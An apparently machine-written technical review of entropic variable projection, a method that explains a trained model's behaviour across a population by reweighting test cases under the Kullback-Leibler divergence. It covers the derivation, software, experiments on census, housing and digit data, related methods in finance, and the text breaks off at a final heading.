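# Jean-Michel Loubes on explaining machine learning models by entropic variable projection

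## What the method is for and what it needs

Entropic variable projection is a statistical method for explaining how a trained machine learning model behaves over a whole population of cases. It answers "what if" questions about that population. For example, if a model predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its developers test it on people who are 38 years old on average, the method can show what the model would predict if their average age were 45 instead. Ethik AI's *How It Works*, a tutorial for the software that carries out the method, reports results for the Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records. The average predicted chance of a high income is 27% at a mean age of 45 and 16% at a mean age of 30.

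The analyst gets these numbers without inventing people. The analyst keeps everyone in the data but gives older people more weight, until the average age reaches 45, and then takes the average prediction under the new weights. François Bachoc, Fabrice Gamboa and colleagues described the method in 2018 in *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection*. The journal *Information and Inference* published the final version in 2023.

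Jean-Michel Loubes, one of the five authors, is a research director at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, on leave from a professorship of mathematics. According to Loubes (2025), he also leads TRIAL, a research chair on trust and responsibility in AI at ANITI, a Toulouse institute that has worked on trustworthy AI since 2019. Of the other four, Gamboa had already studied how engineering simulations respond to their inputs, and Bachoc is a statistician who works on Gaussian processes. Laurent Risser has a background in image analysis, and Max Halford came from Toulouse's computer science institute.

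### Global and local explanations

A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not use, either because they have no access to them or because they can learn little from a long list of fitted parameters. They examine the model on a test set, a collection of cases that developers normally set aside before training. Each case has its features (such as age, years of education and hours worked per week), the model's prediction and, if known, the true outcome. Bachoc and colleagues trained their income models on 25,600 people from the Adult data and kept 6,400 for the test set.

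A local explanation covers a single case, for example that a short employment record was the main reason a loan application was refused. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole data set, for example that it would class more people as high earners if the population were better educated. Bachoc and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Someone facing a decision wants to understand that decision and has little use for a general account of the algorithm, while someone responsible for the model cannot read a hundred thousand separate explanations.

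The two best-known explanation tools are local. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates variations on one case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients indicate which features matter near that case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for one prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join.

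Users can build a global picture by adding local explanations together. The SHAP tutorial *Census income classification with scikit-learn* ranks features by the total size of their credits over everyone in the data. Such a ranking can show that age matters, but not that predicted income climbs with age up to about 50 and then levels off. Other SHAP plots show the direction of each feature's effect for each person, but they describe the population as it is, not an older one. Bachoc and colleagues similarly complain that the importance scores analysts commonly compute for decision trees and related models do not even show whether a feature pushes predictions up or down.

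### The objection to artificial cases

One way to see how age affects a model's predictions is to set everyone's age to 20, leave their other features unchanged, run the model again and average the new predictions, then repeat this for 30, 40 and so on. Plotting these averages against age gives a partial dependence plot.

Bachoc and colleagues think that changing one feature while holding the rest fixed is a poor way to explain a model, because it produces combinations that do not occur, such as the 18-year-old with a PhD in *How It Works*. The model had no such person in its training data, so its prediction is an unchecked extrapolation, and an average over many such people is partly an average of unchecked extrapolations. They extend the objection to counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision would have changed if one person's record had been different. To construct a believable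 alternative record, an analyst needs to know how the data arise or which features influence which others, and often does not.

The method leaves the cases alone and changes only how much each one counts. Ethik AI compares this to loading a die so that the six comes up more often, which raises the average roll without replacing the six with a seven. In an invented example, three people aged 25, 40 and 55 have a mean age of 40, and a model gives them a 10%, 30% and 40% chance of a high income, which averages 27%. If they count 0.543, 0.915 and 1.543 times instead of once each, their mean age becomes 45 and the average prediction rises to about 32%. Other sets of weights would also bring the mean to 45. The method selects the set that departs least from the original data under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The reweighted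 distribution is the "entropic projection" of the method's name.

The drawback is that reweighting a census population by age also changes other characteristics that vary with age. If older people are more often married, the reweighted population also contains more married people, and the 27% in the opening example reflects both changes. A partial dependence plot is meant to show a different quantity, the effect of age on people who are otherwise unchanged, which is why it involves implausible cases. Reweighting on age alone does not measure that effect.

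The documentation also overstates the method's realism a little. According to Ethik AI, the software considers only realistic scenarios. Every person in the reweighted data is real, but if a few of them carry most of the weight, the resulting population may not resemble any that exists. *How It Works* acknowledges that even the smallest possible departure from the original data can be large.

Loubes has since worked on a method that does alter the cases. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the cases of one population must move to match those of another. Under this measure, the smallest change that raises the mean age from 38.6 to 45 is to make everybody 6.4 years older and leave their other features untouched. Correlations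 between features stay the same because everyone's age shifts by the same amount. But the altered records don't describe real people, so the analyst has to run the model on them again, and Monteiro and Loubes cannot compute error rates because no true outcomes exist for them. The objection to artificial cases therefore seems to be a matter of degree, strongest against setting the whole population's age to 18 and much weaker against adding a few years to each person.

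### What a user has to supply

To answer the opening question, a user needs two columns of data: the age of each person in the test set and the model's stored prediction for that person. The prediction can be a yes or no, a probability, or a quantity such as a house price. To ask about education or working hours as well, the user adds those columns. True outcomes are needed only for studying errors, for example whether the model would be less accurate for an older population. Ethik AI's worked example *Adult income classification* uses true outcomes for its accuracy results but not for examining predictions.

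The method needs the model's predictions but not the model itself. Once the predictions exist, each new question requires new weights but no further calls to the model, which is the main reason the method runs so much faster than LIME or SHAP on large data sets. An auditor with a log of past decisions can therefore use the method without access to the system that made them.

Such a log has to be a fair sample, though. Loubes now belongs to Regalia, the Inria project on auditing algorithms from outside. In describing the project, Benoit Rottembourg says that a test for bias can be conclusive only if its queries are representative. Bachoc and colleagues similarly say that their method's results carry over to new cases only if those cases resemble the test set. If a bank's log leaves out the applicants whom staff turned away before the model scored them, reweighting the log cannot add them.

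When a user has the model but no data, Bachoc and colleagues suggest drawing cases from a neutral distribution, such as one in which every value of every feature is equally likely, running the model on them once, and treating the result as the test set. The mathematics works just as well, but the method loses its advantage over partial dependence because the sample would contain many unrealistic cases, such as 18-year-olds with PhDs.

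### From simulation codes to GEMS-AI

The idea comes from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which uncertain inputs matter most in a computer simulation of a structure or physical process. Paul Lemaître, Gamboa and colleagues (2015), in *Density modification-based reliability sensitivity analysis*, shifted the probability distribution of one input at a time and measured how much the estimated probability of failure changed. Because a single simulation run can take hours, they reweighted the runs they already had. Entropic variable projection applies the same reasoning to a trained model instead of simulation code.

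Bachoc, Gamboa, Loubes and Risser first described the method in an October 2018 preprint, *Entropic Variable Boosting for Explainability & Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They already reweighted existing cases and predictions instead of making new ones. Halford then joined them for a revised version, *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (2018; the spelling is the original's). The five dropped the word "boosting", which already names a family of learning algorithms, and acknowledged sensitivity analysis of computer codes as the direct inspiration. The final text contains more experiments than that version.

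The software has also changed its name. The revised preprint directed readers to ethik, a free Python package, and the final text to GEMS-AI. In 2022, Loubes and Risser offered version 1.0 of GEMS-AI and announced a version 2.0 in *Explainability in Machine Learning Using Counterfactuals distributions*, slides for the French industry cluster Aerospace Valley. Version 2.0 was to handle time series, with changes to properties such as periodicity and extreme values, and to add applications to text and models for fairness.

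Version 2.0 does not seem to have appeared. ANITI still lists GEMS.AI in its catalogue of open-source libraries but mentions no new version, although its entry for another explainability library describes a 2024 release. On the Python package index, XAI-ANITI's *ethik* is at version 0.0.4, and its upload record lists tools that were current at the end of 2019. In 2026, Monteiro and Loubes still describe text as future work. Their paper includes an analysis relevant to fairness, but it uses the Wasserstein method and separate code. None of this proves that maintenance has stopped, but a new user should treat the package as a research prototype and not count on fixes. This matters less because the core computation is small enough to reimplement from the published formulas.

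### The legal motive

Bachoc and colleagues give European law as one reason for the work. They say the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a right to an explanation, though legal scholars dispute how far that right extends. They also cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, which requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

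The method fits Article 13 better than the GDPR right. The users in Article 13 are the organisations that operate a system, such as a bank, and a bank can make good use of an account of how its model treats the whole population of applicants. The GDPR right belongs to an individual. Ethik AI motivates the package with the example of a customer who wants to know why the bank's model refused a loan. That customer is asking for a local explanation, which entropic variable projection does not provide.

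The AI Act has since become law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

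## Choosing a change to the data and computing the weights

A stress is a change to the mean of some property across the test set, such as raising the mean age from 38 to 45. The analyst expresses the property as a function Φ, which assigns a number (or a short list of numbers) to each case, and picks a target t for the mean of Φ. For the age stress, Φ is age and t is 45.

Different sets of weights that reach the same target can give different answers. Take five people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, for whom a model predicts 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 stands for a high income. Their mean age is 40 and the share of ones is 40%. An analyst could raise the mean age to 45 by moving weight from the 20-year-old to the 50-year-old until they count 0.167 and 1.833 times. The share of ones would stay at 40%. If the analyst moved weight to the 60-year-old instead, the two weights would be 0.375 and 1.625,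 and the share would rise to 52.5%. Any conclusion about the model therefore depends on the rule for picking the weights. Bachoc and colleagues pick those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### From the target to the weights

If case i in a test set of n cases has weight λᵢ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original is the average of λᵢ log λᵢ. It is zero when every weight is 1 and positive otherwise. For a distribution that gives any probability to a case outside the test set, it is infinite, so the only candidates are reweightings of the existing cases. The problem is to

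minimise (1/n) Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σ λᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σ λᵢΦᵢ = t.

Lagrange multipliers solve it. This standard technique multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, subtracts the results from the quantity to minimise, and sets the derivatives to zero. With multipliers ξ for the target and μ for the average weight, the derivative with respect to λᵢ gives

log λᵢ + 1 − ξ·Φᵢ − μ = 0.

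Each weight is therefore proportional to exp(ξ·Φᵢ), and since the weights must average 1,

λᵢ = exp(ξ·Φᵢ) / Z(ξ), where Z(ξ) = (1/n) Σ exp(ξ·Φᵢ).

If Φ has several components, ξ has one number for each, and ξ·Φᵢ is the sum of the products of corresponding components. The function λ log λ is strictly convex and the constraints are linear, so this solution is the unique minimum.

Only ξ is still unknown. It is the value that minimises the convex function H(ξ) = log Z(ξ) − ξ·t, whose gradient is

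Σ Φᵢ exp(ξ·Φᵢ) / Σ exp(ξ·Φᵢ) − t.

The first term is the mean of Φ under the weights that ξ produces, so the gradient measures how far the weighted mean is from the target. Bachoc and colleagues find ξ by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that decreases H. Because H is convex, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

In the five-person example, ξ = 0 gives everyone a weight of 1, and the gradient is 40 − 45 = −5. Newton's method, a faster alternative to gradient descent, divides the 5-year shortfall by the variance of the ages, which is 200. This gives ξ = 0.025 and a mean age of 44.87. A second step gives ξ = 0.0257 and a mean of 45.

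| Age | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60 | 1 | 1.57 |

Each extra decade of age multiplies the weight by about 1.29. The share of ones rises from 40% to (0.94 + 1.57)/5, or about 50%. The divergence is 0.063, compared with 0.163 and 0.084 for the two sets of weights chosen by hand.

The search has only one unknown for each property being stressed, however large the test set, so it is fast. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2020) report in *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis* that the computation took 0.46 seconds for 10,000 cases with 10 features and 21 stresses of each feature, and 12.3 seconds for a million cases.

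Two conditions guarantee a solution of this form. First, the target must lie strictly inside the range of the data. For the five people, a mean age of exactly 60 would require putting all the weight on the oldest person, which no finite ξ does. With several features, some positively weighted average of the actual cases must meet all the targets at once, so it is not enough for each target to lie within its own range. For example, a mean age of 20 combined with a mean of 16 years of education may be impossible if the data contain no young graduates. Second, the covariance matrix of Φ must be invertible, which rules out redundant constraints. In a survey from a single year, age and year of birth carry the same information, so targets for both either repeat or contradict each other.

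The mathematics comes largely from Imre Csiszár, a Hungarian information theorist who studied this kind of minimisation in papers of 1975 and 1984. Bachoc and colleagues restate his result in their appendix and present the theorems that apply it to test sets as their own.

### Stresses other than a single mean

The same formula covers any property that an analyst can write as a mean.

| Stress | Φ | Target t |
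|---|---|---|
| Mean of one feature x | x | the new mean |
| Means of several features | (x₁, x₂, …) | the new means |
| Variance v of x, with its mean m held | (x, x²) | (m, m² + v) |
| Covariance c of x₁ and x₂, with their means m₁ and m₂ held | (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | (m₁, m₂, m₁m₂ + c) |

The third row works because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so fixing the mean and the mean of the squares also fixes the variance. Raising the variance of the five ages from 200 to 250 gives weights of 1.36, 0.80, 0.67, 0.80 and 1.36. The youngest and oldest count more, and the mean age stays at 40. A covariance stress changes how strongly two features vary together, and setting c to zero can help separate a feature's own influence from the influence of features correlated with it.

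The weights for a yes-or-no feature can be computed without a search. If half the people in a test set are married and the analyst wants 60%, each married person counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times and each unmarried person 0.8 times. Pollsters make the same correction when a sample has too few married people. Φ can also involve predictions and true outcomes. If Φ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the analyst can reweight the test set to lower the error rate and see which features change.

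Ethik AI's package supports fewer kinds of target than the theory does. Its documentation says that it handles only targets on means, although users can transform a feature first. For a variance, it suggests the transformed feature (x − m)², where m is the original mean. This target alone does not fix the mean of x, because the new mean of (x − m)² is the new variance plus the square of any shift in the mean. With a skewed feature such as income, part of the intended increase in variance would instead become an increase in the mean. The two-part Φ in the table prevents this. The package can apply several mean targets jointly, so a user could add x² as a column and set targets for the means of both x and x².

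The package also searches for ξ differently, by minimising the squared distance between the weighted mean and the target. For a single feature, this leads to the same ξ. But the squared distance is not convex, and it becomes almost flat once a few cases hold most of the weight, so a search for an extreme target can stall. The output has a column that records whether each search converged, which is worth checking. The package's ξ seems to be per standard deviation of age, not per year, which matters when comparing its numbers with other code. For a mean age of 45 in the Adult data, it prints 0.42, which makes sense only per standard deviation (about 13.6 years) and is equivalent to roughly 0.03 per year.

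### The stress level τ

A change of five means something different for age, years of education and capital gains in dollars. To plot all features on one axis, Bachoc and colleagues use a stress level τ that runs from −1 to 1. With t₀ for the original mean, the target is

t = t₀ + τ(t₀ − q_low) when τ is negative, and t = t₀ + τ(q_high − t₀) when τ is positive.

Here q_low and q_high are a low and a high quantile of the feature, usually 5% and 95%. In Ethik AI's version of the Adult data, τ = −1 corresponds to a mean age of 19, τ = 0 to 38.5 and τ = 1 to 63. A mean age of 45 corresponds to τ = 0.26. Because 19 is closer to 38.5 than 63 is, τ = −1/3 lowers the mean age by 6.5 years, while τ = 1/3 raises it by 8.2 years.

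The usual range is very wide because its limits are quantiles, which describe individuals, while the target is an average, and averages differ much less between real populations than individuals do. At τ = 1, the average person is as old as someone at the 95% mark of the original data. An analyst can choose a better range by estimating how much the mean could plausibly change, for example between two branches of a bank or over ten years, and converting that into τ. Using quantiles closer to the middle, such as 20% and 80%, also narrows the range.

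The ends of the scale can be unreachable. Most people in the Adult data have no capital gains, so the 5% quantile of that feature is zero, which is also its minimum. The target at τ = −1 is therefore the minimum itself, and no finite ξ reaches it. The same happens at both ends for a yes-or-no feature if each answer accounts for more than 5% of the cases.

### When a few cases carry the weight

In an Ethik AI example, lowering the mean age to 25 puts half of the total weight on 14% of the people, and according to the documentation, the new age distribution does not look much like the original. This target corresponds to τ = −0.69, and the default range extends well beyond it. At τ = −1, the printed value of ξ implies that a 30-year-old gets less than one hundredth of the weight of a 20-year-old. This is hard to reconcile with Bachoc and colleagues' aim of testing a model "within the boundaries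 of its normal behaviour".

A useful check is the effective sample size, a standard formula from survey statistics and simulation:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are 1 and approaches 1 as a single case gets nearly all the weight. In the five-person example it is 25/5.64, or about 4.4 out of 5, so the stress is mild. If the target rises to 55, the 60-year-old has 66% of the weight and the effective sample size falls to about 2.0. Those weights are still the closest to the original that give a mean age of 55.

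Both the effective sample size and its ratio to n matter. If 14% of the people carry half the weight, the effective sample size can be at most 48% of n, or about 3,900 of the 8,141 people in Ethik AI's test set. That is enough for a stable average, so random noise is not the main worry at a mean age of 25. The low ratio points to a difference between the reweighted population and the one on which the developers trained the model, which more data would not fix. Ethik AI says that certifying a model would require a threshold on the divergence, but it does not propose one. Until someone does, an analyst can at least report the effective sample size beside each result.

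### Moving the values instead

Reweighting cannot add values that are missing from the data. If the oldest person in a test set is 60, reweighting cannot show how the model treats 70-year-olds or produce a mean age above 60.

Gamboa and Loubes later helped develop a method without this limit. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, set targets for quantiles instead of means and look for the closest distribution under the Wasserstein distance, as Monteiro and Loubes do. If the target lowers a country's median wage from $2,000 to $1,800, the closest distribution moves every wage between those two to $1,800 and leaves the rest unchanged. This creates a spike at $1,800 and a gap above it, so Il Idrissi and colleagues smooth the change with polynomials that keep people in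 their original order. Because the order within each feature stays the same, so do the rank correlations between features, which reweighting does not guarantee.

In one experiment with a flood model, they widened the assumed range of riverbed roughness from 20–50 to 5–65 and made smaller changes to other inputs. The average water level and even the 97.5% quantile hardly changed, but the highest simulated level rose steeply. Reweighting the original simulations could not have revealed this, because none of them had a roughness outside 20–50.

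Moving values can also show where individual predictions are fragile. Il Idrissi and colleagues trained a neural network on 15,390 attempts to put out a fire with sound waves, and then shifted the upper part of the airflow distribution. Some predictions near 12 metres per second flipped after tiny changes, while those between 13 and 17 did not flip after small ones. Reweighting leaves every prediction unchanged, so it cannot detect such flips.

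Like Monteiro and Loubes's method, this method requires new runs of the model and loses the true outcomes, so an auditor who has only a log of decisions, or who wants to study errors, still needs reweighting. Reweighting also works better for categorical variables, because it can raise the share of married people, whereas moving a person part of the way from unmarried to married makes no sense.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also object that the size and range of a stress on the mean are subjective, and that non-specialists find the Kullback-Leibler divergence hard to grasp. The second objection is fair, but the first also applies to their own method, which requires at least as many choices. Their airflow experiment uses 14 constraints and a polynomial degree that they describe as arbitrary.

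### The same weights in financial risk

Insurers and banks, like engineers, reweight simulations they have already run. In *Reverse sensitivity testing*, Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019) apply the stress to the model's output and then look at the inputs. In one example, they simulate 100,000 scenarios for an insurer and raise its 90% Value-at-Risk, the loss it should exceed only one time in ten, by 10%. They find the closest distribution to the original, under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that has this higher Value-at-Risk, and check which inputs have changed most. Scenarios below the new Value-at-Risk all get the same weight, and those at or above it all get the same larger weight. The equivalent for an income model would be to raise the share of high-income predictions and see how age and education shift.

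This field also has the more complete software. Pesenti, Bettini and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario Weights for Importance Measurement (SWIM)*, present an R package that needs only a table of cases. In their introductory example, three losses add up to a total. Raising the mean of the first loss from 100 to 110 also raises the mean of a correlated loss from 99.9 to 102.4, while the mean of an independent loss stays at 100.0. The mean total rises from 300.0 to 312.4, so about a fifth of the increase comes from the correlated loss, which the analyst did not choose to change. SWIM can stress standard deviations and products of features as well as means, so it covers the variance and covariance stresses that Ethik AI's package does not offer directly.

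Researchers in finance have also considered other measures of closeness. Pesenti (2022), in *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling*, uses the Wasserstein distance, and the current version of SWIM offers both this and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2026), in *Stress Testing with f-divergences*, study a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They give special attention to another member, the χ² divergence, which penalises the squared deviations of the weights from 1.

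For a Value-at-Risk stress, Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas found that every strictly convex member of the family gives the same weights. For a stress on a mean, the choice of closeness measure can matter, mainly when the stress is strong. In the five-person example with a target of 45, the χ² weights are 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50, and the share of ones is again about 50%. With a target of 55, the share of ones is 74% under the Kullback-Leibler weights and 67% under the χ² weights.

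## Reading the effect on predictions and errors

Once the analyst has the weights, every result is a weighted average or a ratio of weighted sums. Bachoc and colleagues define the following measures, where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for case i and yᵢ is the true outcome. ŷᵢ and yᵢ are each either 1 or 0 in the first four rows.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of positive predictions | (1/n) Σ λᵢŷᵢ |
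| Error rate | (1/n) Σ λᵢ, summed over cases with ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ |
| True positive rate | weight of cases with ŷ = 1 and y = 1, divided by weight of cases with y = 1 |
| "False positive rate" | weight of cases with ŷ = 1 and y = 0, divided by weight of cases with ŷ = 1 |
| Mean prediction M (regression) | (1/n) Σ λᵢŷᵢ |
| Variance of predictions (regression) | (1/n) Σ λᵢ(ŷᵢ − M)² |
| Root mean square error (regression) | √[(1/n) Σ λᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²] |

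If a model chooses among several classes, the analyst computes the share of predictions for each class.

The paper calculates its "false positive rate" by dividing false positives by predicted positives, which gives what is usually called the false discovery rate. The usual false positive rate divides by actual negatives, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose that only the 50- and 60-year-old in the earlier five-person example have high incomes. The model is then wrong about the 40-year-old and the 50-year-old. Raising the mean age from 40 to 45 lowers the false discovery rate from 50% to 37%, but raises the usual false positive rate from 33% to 42%. Bachoc and colleagues plot their measure against the true positive rate as the population changes, and call the result a ROC curve. It isn't comparable to an ordinary ROC curve, which uses the usual false positive rate and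 varies the model's decision threshold.

### Income, education and age

The main experiment uses the Adult data, which has about 32,000 people and 14 features. Bachoc and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier and two classifiers that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest. They then applied 21 stress levels to each of five numeric features in the 6,400 test cases.

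Education stood out, with the share of people the models classed as high earners rising with the average level of education. The share also rose with age at the young end of the scale. In their revised preprint, Bachoc and colleagues added that this rise stopped at a stress level of about 0.25, which they equated with an age of 34. That age cannot be right, because a level of 0.25 corresponds to a mean age of about 45. The final text omits this remark.

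Ethik AI gives exact figures for a different model, trained with the LightGBM library. Raising the mean education code from 5 to 14, where 13 stands for a bachelor's degree, raises the average predicted chance of a high income from 9% to 55%. The results for age include accuracy:

| Mean age | Average predicted chance of a high income | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a low income |
|---|---|---|---|
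| 19 | 0.007 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| 30 | 0.156 | 0.914 | 0.844 |
| 45 | 0.272 | 0.866 | 0.728 |

The last column is not in the documentation. It assumes that the predicted chances are right on average, and it affects how to interpret the accuracy figures. The model makes more mistakes in an older population, mainly because that population has more high earners and so fewer easy cases. Yet its accuracy advantage over the trivial rule grows from 0.2 percentage points to 7 and then to almost 14.

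The same caution applies to the error curves of the three original classifiers. Increasing the mean of education or weekly working hours affected errors most, and longer hours made prediction hardest. Bachoc and colleagues explain that people with high incomes usually work long hours, but long hours do not always bring a high income. That is plausible, but part of the increase in error may again come from a more even mix of high and low earners. Plotting the trivial rule's error beside the model's would help separate the two explanations.

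Each point on a curve describes a population with a certain average, not the individuals who have that value, so the result for a mean age of 45 includes people aged 25 and 65. Bachoc and colleagues stressed education and working hours together with XGBoost, and report that predictions for the most educated people decline slightly above 52 hours a week. Strictly, the decline occurs in populations that average more than 52 hours.

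Averaging can also hide a peak. Monteiro and Loubes compared reweighting with their own Wasserstein method on the Adult data in 2026. Both methods showed the same trends for education and working hours, but only the Wasserstein method showed predicted incomes peaking in middle age. Reweighting gave larger shifts, as one would expect when correlated features move too.

### Effects that differ by direction

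A curve can show that a feature matters more in one direction than the other. Bachoc and colleagues show this with a random forest that predicts house prices in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 observations and 13 features. The average predicted price rises by $3,000 when the average number of rooms moves from a stress level of −0.5 to the original mean, and by another $6,800 when it moves from the mean to 0.5. They conclude that the number of rooms matters more for large houses. Some of the difference may come from the stress scale, whose steps can be larger above the mean than below it. The share of residents with low social status has a nearly symmetrical effect, lowering the average predicted price by $5,100 over the first interval and $5,300 over the second.

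The forest's built-in importance scores for these two features, 14,852 and 15,227, don't contain this information, and neither does the ranking in the Python package. According to Ethik AI's *Module ethik.cache_explainer*, the package scores a feature by the average distance of its curve from the unstressed prediction, ignoring the sign. It first rescales all the curves by the lowest and highest values across every feature, so adding one influential feature can lower the scores of the others. The ranking is useful for choosing which of a hundred curves to look at, but it doesn't replace looking at them.

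### Image pixels and running times

Bachoc and colleagues also applied the method to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 60,000 images, and it correctly classified more than 99% of another 10,000. Treating each of the 784 pixels as a feature, they compared how often the network predicted each digit at stress levels of 1 and −1. A value of 0.15 on the resulting map means the network predicts the digit 15 percentage points more often when the pixel is bright. On these maps, the bottom of a 6 matters more than its top stroke, and the most distinctive part of a 9 is the join between its loop and tail.

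The whole computation took about 9 seconds on a laptop for all ten digits, while LIME took about 7 hours and SHAP about 10 for the digit seven alone. The comparison is uneven because LIME and SHAP are local methods, so Bachoc and colleagues ran them on every test image of a seven and averaged the results. The test set has about a thousand sevens, so LIME took roughly 25 seconds per image and SHAP roughly 35. Someone who wants to know why the network misread one particular image would therefore wait only about half a minute. These timings already appear in the revised preprint, so they describe the LIME and SHAP software of that time.

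A simulation with three features and 2,000 cases gives a closer comparison. Bachoc and colleagues computed Shapley values for the whole data set in about 110 seconds, while their own method took 4 seconds.

The cost of the method grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of features. The final paper gives these times for 21 stress levels per feature:

| Features | Cases | Seconds |
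|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7.79 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7.93 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 86.0 |

The times are longer than those from 2020, but still short enough for an analyst to repeat the computation hundreds of times.

### The model's curve and the data's curve

Bachoc and colleagues conclude that "age has a positive impact on having higher income" when the weights that raise the mean age to 45 also raise the share of high incomes. This sounds like a finding about people, but the method is meant to explain a model. The distinction matters because an analyst can compute the same kind of curve from the true outcomes, without any model, and the two curves are almost the same when the model is accurate.

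The reason is simple arithmetic. For yes-or-no predictions, the gap between the two curves is

(1/n) Σ λᵢŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ λᵢyᵢ = (1/n) Σ λᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ).

Correct predictions contribute nothing to the right-hand side. False positives add their weight and false negatives subtract theirs, so the gap cannot exceed the weighted error rate. At a mean age of 19, Ethik AI's model has an error rate of 0.4%, so the predicted and actual shares of high earners differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. At a mean age of 45 they could differ by up to 13 points, but in practice the two kinds of error partly cancel. The MNIST network is almost always right, so maps made from the correct labels would probably look much the same as maps made from its predictions. The join in the 9 may therefore be distinctive of nines in general rather than of how this network recognises them.

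Even an inaccurate model can reproduce the data's curve. Near the original mean, the slope of the curve for predictions is the covariance of the feature and the predictions divided by the variance of the feature, which is also the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions with that feature as the only input. In the five-person example, the slope is 4/200 = 0.02 per year, so five extra years add about 10 percentage points, as the full calculation found. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression gives its predicted probabilities the same covariance with each feature as the true outcomes have in the training data. Its curve therefore starts with the same slope as the data's curve, even if the model misclassifies many people.

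Bachoc and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated cases with five independent, normally distributed features. They generated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic formula with coefficients −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the curves recovered the signs and order of the coefficients. Because the features are normal, weighting the cases to stress one feature shifts its bell curve without changing the shape, and because they are independent, the other four don't change. At a stress level of 1, the share of yes outcomes should be about 84% for the coefficient of 4, 69% for 2 and 50% for 0. But the simulation used the true outcomes in place of a trained model's predictions. It therefore confirms that the method describes a simple data set correctly, but doesn't show that the method reveals how a model works.

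A bank that wants to know how many applicants its model would approve if they were older on average needs only the curve for predictions. That curve isn't enough to show that the model relies on age, because a model that never sees age can still have a steep age curve if it uses features that vary with age. In the Boston data, a linear model gives distance from employment centres a coefficient of −3.10, so greater distance lowers the predicted price if the other features stay fixed. Yet raising the average distance from a stress level of −0.5 to the original mean increases the random forest's average predicted price by 1.7. The two models differ, but the opposite signs are still a reason not to read a curve as a coefficient.

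Analysts who have true outcomes should therefore plot both curves. The weights depend only on the stressed feature, so the second curve takes one more weighted average, or in the package a second call with the outcomes in place of the predictions. The model predicts too many or too few positives for a given kind of population where the curves separate. Where they coincide, it reproduces a pattern in the data, though the plot doesn't show how. In the five-person example, the predicted and actual shares of high earners are both 40% at the original mean age. At a mean age of 45 they are 50% and 56%, and only by comparing the two can an analyst see that the model predicts too few high earners in the older population.

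### Sampling error

A different test set from the same population would give slightly different curves. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the reweighted distribution approaches the one the whole population would give, and that the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/(p+2)), where n is the number of cases and p is the number of features. This is very slow, since with 14 features and 6,400 cases the factor is about 0.58, and halving it would take about 65,000 times as many cases.

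Fortunately, the bound covers the joint distribution of all the features, the predictions and the outcomes, while an analyst usually wants one average. The error of a single average shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, which for 6,400 cases is a factor of 0.0125. For a fixed target t, standard large-sample theory gives the standard error of the mean prediction M as

√[(1/n²) Σ λᵢ²(ŷᵢ − M − b(Φᵢ − t))²],

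where b is the weighted covariance of Φ and the predictions divided by the weighted variance of Φ. The weights enter as squares, so the error grows when a few cases carry most of the weight.

The package does not compute intervals by default. On request, it draws several subsamples, each about 80% of the test set, recomputes the result for each, and reports the 5% and 95% quantiles. In Ethik AI's example with ten subsamples, the interval for the average prediction at a mean age of 45 runs from 0.271 to 0.275.

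This interval is too narrow. The source code in Ethik AI's *Module ethik.utils* keeps or drops each case by an independent random draw, so no case can appear twice in a subsample. Subsamples that share most of their cases resemble each other more than independent test sets would. If a subsample keeps a fraction f of the cases, the variance of its average around the full average is (1 − f)/f times the true sampling variance. For f = 0.8 this factor is a quarter, so the spread is half the true standard error.

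Doubling the distance from the centre corrects for this and gives an interval of roughly 0.269 to 0.276, although ten subsamples are too few to estimate a 5% quantile well. The bootstrap works better. It draws n cases with replacement several hundred times and recomputes the weights for each draw. To compare the curves for predictions and outcomes, the analyst should use the same draws for both and compute an interval for the difference between them.

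### Estimating errors in a new population

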